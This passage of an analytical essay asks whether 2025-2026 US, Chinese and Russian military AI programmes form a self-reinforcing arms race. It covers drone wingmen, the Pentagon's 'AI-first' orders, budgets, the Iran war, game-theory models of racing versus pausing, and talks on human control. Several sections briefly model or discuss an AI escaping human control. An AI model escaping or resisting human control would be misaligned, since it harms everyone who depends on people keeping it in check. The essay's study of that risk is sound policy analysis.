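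Anduril had a strong commercial reason to have a factory working by March, regardless of the parade in Beijing. It was still competing with General Atomics, which makes the YFQ-42A, and a working factory was useful evidence for its bid. The U.S. Air Force had not yet said how many drones it would buy, and it did not award production contracts until June. The factory was meant to build about 50 drones a year at first and eventually 150, although Anduril did not yet have orders for that many.

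The Air Force also had its own reasons for wanting uncrewed wingmen. Its fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft are so expensive, and former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expected a wingman to cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service. China is part of this reasoning, since a small fleet is a bigger problem against a large opponent. But this concern is a response to decades of Chinese missiles, ships and aircraft, and would remain even if China had no AI.

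China may also have built wingmen because the United States was building them. The American wingman programme had been public for two and a half years by the time of the parade, and the PLA studies American projects closely. Alternatively, both air forces may simply have wanted a cheap aircraft that doesn't put a pilot at risk.

Judged by the five questions, the episode is weaker evidence of a self-reinforcing race than it first appears. Officials reportedly named the rival, but they did so anonymously and at a convenient moment. The parade came too late to explain the programme and can explain at most a few months of haste. Copying a useful machine is weak evidence of fear, and competition for the contract would probably have produced much of the haste anyway.

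### "Speed wins"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises. In the AI strategy, he ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. His instructions are unusually specific:

- the newest AI models must reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release;
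- within 180 days, new contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers' own policies do not limit lawful military applications;
- an office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days;
- a board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not set by law;
- officials must review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

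He also started seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Swarm Forge, brings elite units and technology companies together to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network develops AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. Ender's Foundry works on simulation, and Project Grant on deterrence. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are mostly for office work, and GenAI.mil is meant to give three million staff access to leading American models.

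The remaining project, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Technical intelligence is largely knowledge of foreign equipment, such as Ukrainian and Russian engineers get from wreckage. Open Arsenal is the part of the strategy most plainly designed to create a reaction. In Richardson's terms, it would raise the coefficient k, because the United States would respond faster to whatever a rival built.

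Elsewhere, the Department of War assumes the race exists without arguing for it. The phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre disputed in a 2021 article, appears in an instruction to buy systems with replaceable parts. Hegseth does not name China or Russia. He writes that the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI and that the pace of American companies is what fuels the race.

If that is the real reason, a slowdown in China would change little, because companies in California would keep releasing models. But the strategy has a classified annex, which may well discuss particular rivals. Governments also have reason not to admit in a public document that they are behind, so Hegseth's claim of a lead doesn't disprove the unnamed officials' view that the drone programme was lagging.

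Hegseth accepts some of the dangers Scharre warned about. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles. Chinese specialists have complained that the PLA's testing is weak, and a PLA officer who wants to field a system early can now cite the American example.

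Air University reported that Hegseth told his chief AI office to measure how quickly each project delivers and promised that "speed dominates". But seven months after the memorandum, Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, used autonomous drones as a case study and identified eight bottlenecks still hindering the military's adoption of AI.

### China in second place

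Two weeks after the AI strategy, Hegseth published the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), which fits badly with the earlier document. It made defence of the American homeland the first priority and deterring China the second. Army Times (2026) described this as supplanting a longstanding goal of countering China. Hegseth wanted a "decent peace" and more contact between the two countries' armed forces, and wrote that the American aim was not to dominate China or to "strangle or humiliate" it. The strategy presents AI as one of the advances that could help the defence industry produce more weapons.

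He called Russia a "persistent but manageable threat" to NATO's eastern members and wanted European allies to take the lead against it. This is further evidence that Russia is not prompting the United States to speed up its AI programmes, except through lessons from the war in Ukraine.

CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* compares the strategy with earlier ones. In 2018 China and Russia were joint principal priorities, and in 2022 the Biden administration put China clearly first. If these rankings measured American concern about China, that concern would have peaked and then fallen, and the growth in AI and drone programmes would need another explanation.

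The ranking may be misleading. CSIS notes that the homeland missions used less than 1% of American troops. It also cites classified guidance from March 2025 that reportedly called China the Pentagon's "sole pacing threat", meaning the rival against which it measures its forces. Arguments within the administration over China, during trade talks with Beijing, reportedly delayed the public document, so its mild language may reflect the talks more than military planning. Hegseth still wanted a strong defence along the chain of islands off China's coast, and he praised the speed and quality of China's military build-up.

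In Jervis's spiral model, this kind of reassurance should help if Beijing believes it. But Chinese officials could read the AI strategy too, and an order with deadlines is easier to believe than a promise of good intentions. They could also see what the Pentagon requested in April.

### The request for drones

The Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion in its 2026 financial year budget for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones. The request for autonomous systems is about 1.3% of the $1.01 trillion that Congress approved for the department that year. Scharre's 0.7% for 2020 covered AI research, so comparing the two shares does not measure growth.

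The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" for 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Contested logistics means keeping forces supplied under attack. The request was four times the 2026 figure and 3.7% of a requested budget of $1.45 trillion. The Pentagon requested another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the wingmen. This included just under $1 billion for the Air Force to buy wingmen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*.

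Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) noted that the budget of one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new sum covers all the department's work on unmanned systems, including training and maintenance, so much of the apparent growth is money moved from elsewhere. The fourfold increase is a fairer measure, though the two figures it compares don't cover quite the same things.

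Congress had approved none of this by early September. The Pentagon put only a small part of the request in its regular budget and hoped to get the rest through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a spending bill by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) gives this split, in billions of dollars, for three of the administration's favourite programmes.

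| Programme | Hoped for through reconciliation | Requested in the regular budget |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warfare Group | 53.6 | 1.0 |
| AI Arsenal | 29.5 | none |
| Golden Dome missile defence | 17.5 | 0.4 |

So almost 99% of the money for these three programmes depended on a bill that Congress had not passed. The House and two congressional committees supported the $1 billion for the autonomous warfare group in their versions of the regular defence bills. Congress might still provide the rest through reconciliation, as it had provided about $152 billion for defence in 2025. But in November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee criticised that method. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the committee thought reliance on reconciliation threatened the missile defence programme. In its *Explanatory Statement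 for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argued for steady annual increases, including for drones, instead of "one-time infusions of cash".

The wider request was 44% larger than the 2026 budget, which complicates the case that there is no arms race. Wallace, whose definition Scharre used, thought growth above 10% a year after inflation was typical of arms races, so the United States would easily meet that part of the definition if Congress approved the whole sum. But the definition also requires a rival's spending to surge at the same time, with the rivalry as the cause. AI is also a small part of the increase. The extra money for autonomous systems and the whole AI Arsenal come to about $70 billion, or 16% of the additional $441 billion.

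Officials justified the drone money mostly by citing other countries' wars. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine, where drones fight drones cheaply and in large numbers, and said the technology now changes in weeks. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the autonomous warfare group absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era project to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The group therefore inherited a purpose connected with China, but the example of Ukraine at least partly explains what changed between the Biden programme and the 2027 request.

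### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American forces used Maven, a system first built to sort drone video, to help strike targets. The war gave the Pentagon an immediate use for faster targeting that did not depend on any Chinese or Russian advance. Three weeks into the war, Reuters' *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026) linked the American military's growing interest in drones to battlefield successes in Ukraine and Iran.

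The war cannot explain the size of the 2027 budget request, because Trump had called for $1.5 trillion before it began, as CSIS recorded at the time. But the war did lead the White House to ask Congress in June for about $67 billion in supplemental defence funding, more than it wanted for all autonomous systems in 2027.

The Senate committee drew its lessons from American operations throughout the year, by far the largest of which was the war with Iran. It praised the troops and their most advanced weapons but listed several problems: too few munitions, too little factory capacity, slow purchases of new technology and slow learning from modern battlefields. Better targeting software would not solve any of these problems and would worsen the munitions shortage.

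Suppose a force has 1,000 missiles and fires one at each target. If its staff can find and approve 50 targets a day, the missiles last 20 days. If software raises that to 200 a day, they last five. The faster force does more damage in the first week, which may decide a short war. In a longer war, its factories must make four times as many missiles to sustain that pace. A country that adopts AI targeting therefore has a reason to build more ordinary weapons too. A rival that can make missiles in bulk may have less to fear from the software than its speed suggests.

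China did not fight in the war, but it had an indirect part. Semafor reports that Iranian drones and missiles use BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. The Chinese government began building BeiDou in the 1990s and claims more than a billion users, so Iran's use of it does not prove that China helped with particular attacks. But it does show that a system China built for its own independence can strengthen another opponent of the United States. American planners who saw those weapons in action had another reason to think about Chinese technology.

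### What Beijing and Moscow had already decided

The events of 2026 would form a loop only if China or Russia sped up because of the American order, the budget request or the war. Several of their programmes that look like responses predate these events.

Russia finished its latest ten-year armaments programme in December 2025, a month before Hegseth's memorandum and more than two months before the war with Iran. China's September 2026 computing target is part of the five-year plan it adopted in March, when the war was only days or weeks old, and such plans take far longer than that to write. The network of computing hubs proposed in June looks more like a response to the chip controls.

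Chinese companies had also started putting new models into weapons without waiting for an American order to accelerate. Semafor reports that within months of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, the state arms manufacturer Norinco had built a DeepSeek-powered system into an autonomous combat vehicle. A Chinese company's success sped up this weapon, but an American general would still see a rival moving faster, just as Chinese officers see American models spreading through the Pentagon within weeks of their release.

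Military writing is harder to date in this way. In November 2026 Zhang and Meng considered in the PLA's newspaper how commanders could keep fighting after a strike on their headquarters. Their interest in the problem need not have come from the Iran war, because American forces also struck Iraqi headquarters in 1991, and Chinese officers had drawn lessons from that war long before.

A real reply may also take longer than a few months. Kania read China's defence white paper of July 2019 as an answer to the American strategy of January 2018, published eighteen months earlier. On the same timetable, a reply to Hegseth's order would appear in the summer of 2027.

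## Talks, pledges and models of restraint, 2023 to 2026

A self-reinforcing race should be hard to stop, because a country that slows down becomes vulnerable to a rival that keeps going. If China, Russia or the United States gave up an AI programme it wanted, that would be good evidence against a strong feedback loop. A refusal to slow down is harder to interpret, because a state may keep going out of fear of its rival or because it wants the technology anyway. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to distinguish these motives.

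### Building whatever the other does

The British officers who considered the Seistan railway in 1903 faced something close to a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual two-state version, each state decides whether to build a weapon or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each result is for each state, with state A's number first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
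|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B, so both build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't solve the problem, since each state gains by breaking it.

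People often use this game to explain why a race feeds itself, but strictly it describes a race that doesn't. A builds whatever B does, so A is not reacting to B. In Richardson's equations this would be a race with plenty of grievance and a reaction coefficient of zero. (Reaction comes back if the two play many rounds, because A can then hold back for as long as B does.)

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the game to AI. They define a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. They assume that alignment work slows capability growth. They conclude that each state will cut alignment to the lowest level it can tolerate, and they expect much the same of competing AI companies.

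Suppose a state reaches a capability of 10 if it races and 8 if it takes care, and ψ is 2. Two careful states score 8 − (2 × 8) = −8 each, and two racing states score −10. A state that races alone scores −6 and its careful rival −12. The four outcomes rank in the same order as in the table, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But if ψ is 0.5, two racing states score 5 each and two careful ones only 4, so both prefer to race and there is no dilemma. The formula produces a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a rival's gain hurts a state more than an equal gain of its own helps it.

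The size of ψ also does not affect what a state does. Racing adds 2 to its score whether ψ is 2, 0.5 or zero, so under this formula a state that cared nothing about its rival would race just as hard. The formula omits any harm from an AI that escapes control, so it does not fit a government that fears this. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that strategic defeat is an immediate danger while misalignment lies in the future.

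### When the winner can lose too

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include that harm. They ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful work, could ever serve a state's own interest. Critics of a moratorium say it could not, because whoever stopped would hand the prize to the other side. In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing, under these assumptions:

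- a state that wins safely gets 1;
- a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1;
- if the winner's AI escapes control, both states lose C;
- a winner that paused always keeps control, while a winner that raced loses control 15% of the time;
- racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses.

The 15% is a rough choice that draws on surveys of AI researchers. Two equally capable states each win half the time if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time when uncertainty about the technology is low (σ = 0.1 in the model).

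From this Roussel and colleagues derive how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause:

If the rival pauses: C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

If the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

L is the state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and B, the boost from racing, is 0.15 divided by σ. Suppose the rivals are equal, so L is 0.5, the winner takes everything, so W is 1, and σ is 0.1, so B is 1.5. A state then prefers to pause if its rival pauses once C reaches 1.59, but it prefers to pause if its rival races only once C reaches 8.86.

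The next table gives one state's average result for three values of C. A safe defeat counts as zero, so C = 5 means a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe victory is good.

| Choices | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

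When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the states again face the prisoner's dilemma. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. When C is 5, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. The race is self-reinforcing only in this last case, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", because each state speeds up only if the other does.

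In a self-reinforcing race between two states, neither could safely stop alone, but they could stop together, since neither would gain by breaking a mutual pause. A race that each state runs for its own reasons would be harder to end by agreement. Failed talks are therefore poor evidence that the race is self-reinforcing, and may even be evidence against it.

Unequal rivals can make different choices. If the leading state would win 88% of the time when both race or both pause, it prefers to pause once C passes 1.35, even against a racing rival. The weaker state keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches 3.56, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up, so between those values the leader pauses while the weaker state races.

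The thresholds also depend heavily on the other assumptions. If the loser in a contest of equals keeps 30% of the prize, the two thresholds fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner takes everything and σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives a smaller advantage.

The model's weakest assumption may be how it represents a pause. One state always wins, even when both pause, so a "pause" in the model is slower and perfectly safe development. While a real moratorium lasted, neither state would get the prize, which makes stopping less attractive than it is in the model. The model also has only two states and one round. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a pause harder, which would matter if Russia ever came close to building superintelligence.

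In practice, governments act on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived harm is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety. But President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025. Two members of the team are not neutral on the question, because they belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

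### Three dangers, and the problem of cheating

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue against racing but do not use a formal model. They warn that the United States might lose, since at most one country can reach superintelligence first, and that a race could lead to war or end with people losing control of AI altogether.

Miscalculation could lead to war. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missiles or aircraft, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger and both expect to win. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its computer systems. A government that saw its rival's AI improving very fast might attack before the rival's lead became decisive. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would lightly bomb the data centres of another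 nuclear power. But they note that Washington risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

A race would make loss of control more likely by leaving less time for alignment research and encouraging secrecy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024, saying that a healthy American lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China does not attack first and the US government cares enough about safety to give up some of its lead. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much.

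They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Washington has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which they take as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either. If they are right, American restraint now would prevent a race, which should be easier than ending one.

Critics usually object to any moratorium because a state could cheat undetected, since satellites cannot photograph algorithms. Rendall and colleagues concede that states may not accept the inspections an agreement would need. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would defeat an agreement that relied on counting chips.

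How much this matters depends on how much a government fears a catastrophe. In the numerical case above, with equal rivals and C at 5, pausing is the better bet if a state thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will pause too. With C at 2, it needs to be 79% sure. Badly frightened governments could therefore manage with weak inspections, while those only slightly worried would need very good ones.

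Rendall and colleagues put more hope in sharing solutions to alignment, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States would benefit if the Soviets used the idea, even without inspecting their weapons. This kind of help can make a race safer without slowing it.

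### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have so far preferred promises that require little of them. In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI but accepted no limits on building it.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such joint statement by the leaders of the two countries. It was a political commitment rather than a treaty, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It also set no rules for AI that detects incoming missiles or advises a president about them, where a mistake could be just as dangerous.

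The United States had already adopted the same policy for its own weapons in 2022, and China was not known to be planning to let a machine launch missiles, so there is no sign that either country gave up a programme. The statement may still be useful in a crisis or as a starting point for further talks, but it is little evidence of whether the two could agree to stop doing something they wanted to do.

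Russia was not part of it. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating if an attack killed the country's leaders, as a precedent for automating nuclear decisions. They think such automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Russia is closer to that description than China or the United States.

### Talks without governments

Scholars and former officials often talk when governments won't. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. In 2024 participants published an AI glossary so that each side would know what the other meant by terms such as "general AI".

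These unofficial talks bind nobody, and nothing suggests that they slowed any programme. Official talks have not always achieved more. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. The unofficial talks continued, and China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered another discussion at Brookings that October.

### Trump and Xi, May to November 2026

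Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, a month after the release of Claude Mythos alarmed officials in both countries. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two "AI superpowers" would start talking and work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other groups outside government control. The two countries can share this goal without either slowing down. Bessent also said China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. If American officials believe that, they have a reason to race and negotiate at the same time.

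The talks began in September, when Chinese and American officials held what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) called the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations. The Geneva meeting had been outside that framework. When Xi visited Washington later that month, American officials announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. But the two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

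The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reported that the two governments would discuss the technology's benefits and risks and set up a communication channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

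In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Of the items on the agenda, the assessments come closest to slowing a programme, because they might delay a release if the two countries ever agreed on them.

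The incident channel was much less developed. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether the November talks took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The moratorium model predicts the reverse for unequal rivals, with the leader more willing to stop than the laggard. But a laggard has an obvious reason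 to ask the leader for restraint, and in practice Beijing had also refused to slow down.

The next day Bessent announced a bigger result. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should start without a person involved.

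A rule about every military decision would affect any drone that picks its own target, while a rule about major operations would allow a thousand such drones as long as a person had ordered the attack. The narrower rule would only forbid letting AI order a major operation, which hardly any general would want to do. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

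No military programme is known to have slowed because of the pledge. Nothing Bessent said would change the American order, issued in January, to get new models into the armed forces within 30 days. He insisted that competition would not affect the agreement, but also said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The new American rule on rented computing power took effect on the day the presidents met. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own.

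Some of this may change, as Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. But Bessent's own account shows that the two governments have largely separated the subjects they will negotiate from the ones they compete over.

### Autonomous weapons

Limits on autonomous weapons would require armed forces to give up more. Diplomats have discussed such limits in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new treaty. Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough and rejects new binding limits.

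Russia also has a practical reason to refuse, since a strict rule on human control would stop it from using the V2U drones that get past Ukrainian jamming. Russia's refusal is therefore better evidence of a feedback loop than vague American or Chinese promises are, but that loop is between Russia and Ukraine.

China sounds more willing. In 2018 it called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. It defined these weapons by five features: they are lethal, they act without human intervention from start to finish, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would fall outside this definition, so China could support the ban and keep nearly everything the PLA is likely to want.

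The United States has preferred voluntary principles. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible use of military AI. More than fifty countries endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and permits autonomous weapons that pass a review.

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 152 to 4 for its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia voted against it, the United States voted for it and China abstained. A year later the Assembly passed another by 166 votes to 3, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. In 2025 the United States changed sides and joined Russia in voting against that year's resolution.

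These resolutions expressed concern and asked for reports and consultations. They were not binding, and there is no evidence that they delayed any of the three countries' weapons. No known Chinese or Russian breakthrough preceded the American change of vote. The Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI explains the change at least as well as fear of a rival does.

### Britain's proposal

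On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the prime minister's office, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

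The compact is still a proposal and binds no one, including Britain. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. British companies therefore need not slow down while he negotiates. China, Russia and the United States all belong to the G20, so it is one of the few forums where Britain could put a plan to all three.

Human oversight should be the easiest part to agree on, because Washington and Beijing already endorse it in general terms and could sign without changing anything. Disclosure and independent checks would be harder to accept, because a government that reported a serious incident would reveal to its rivals what its models could do, and an inspector who could confirm that a model was safe would probably also learn how capable it was.
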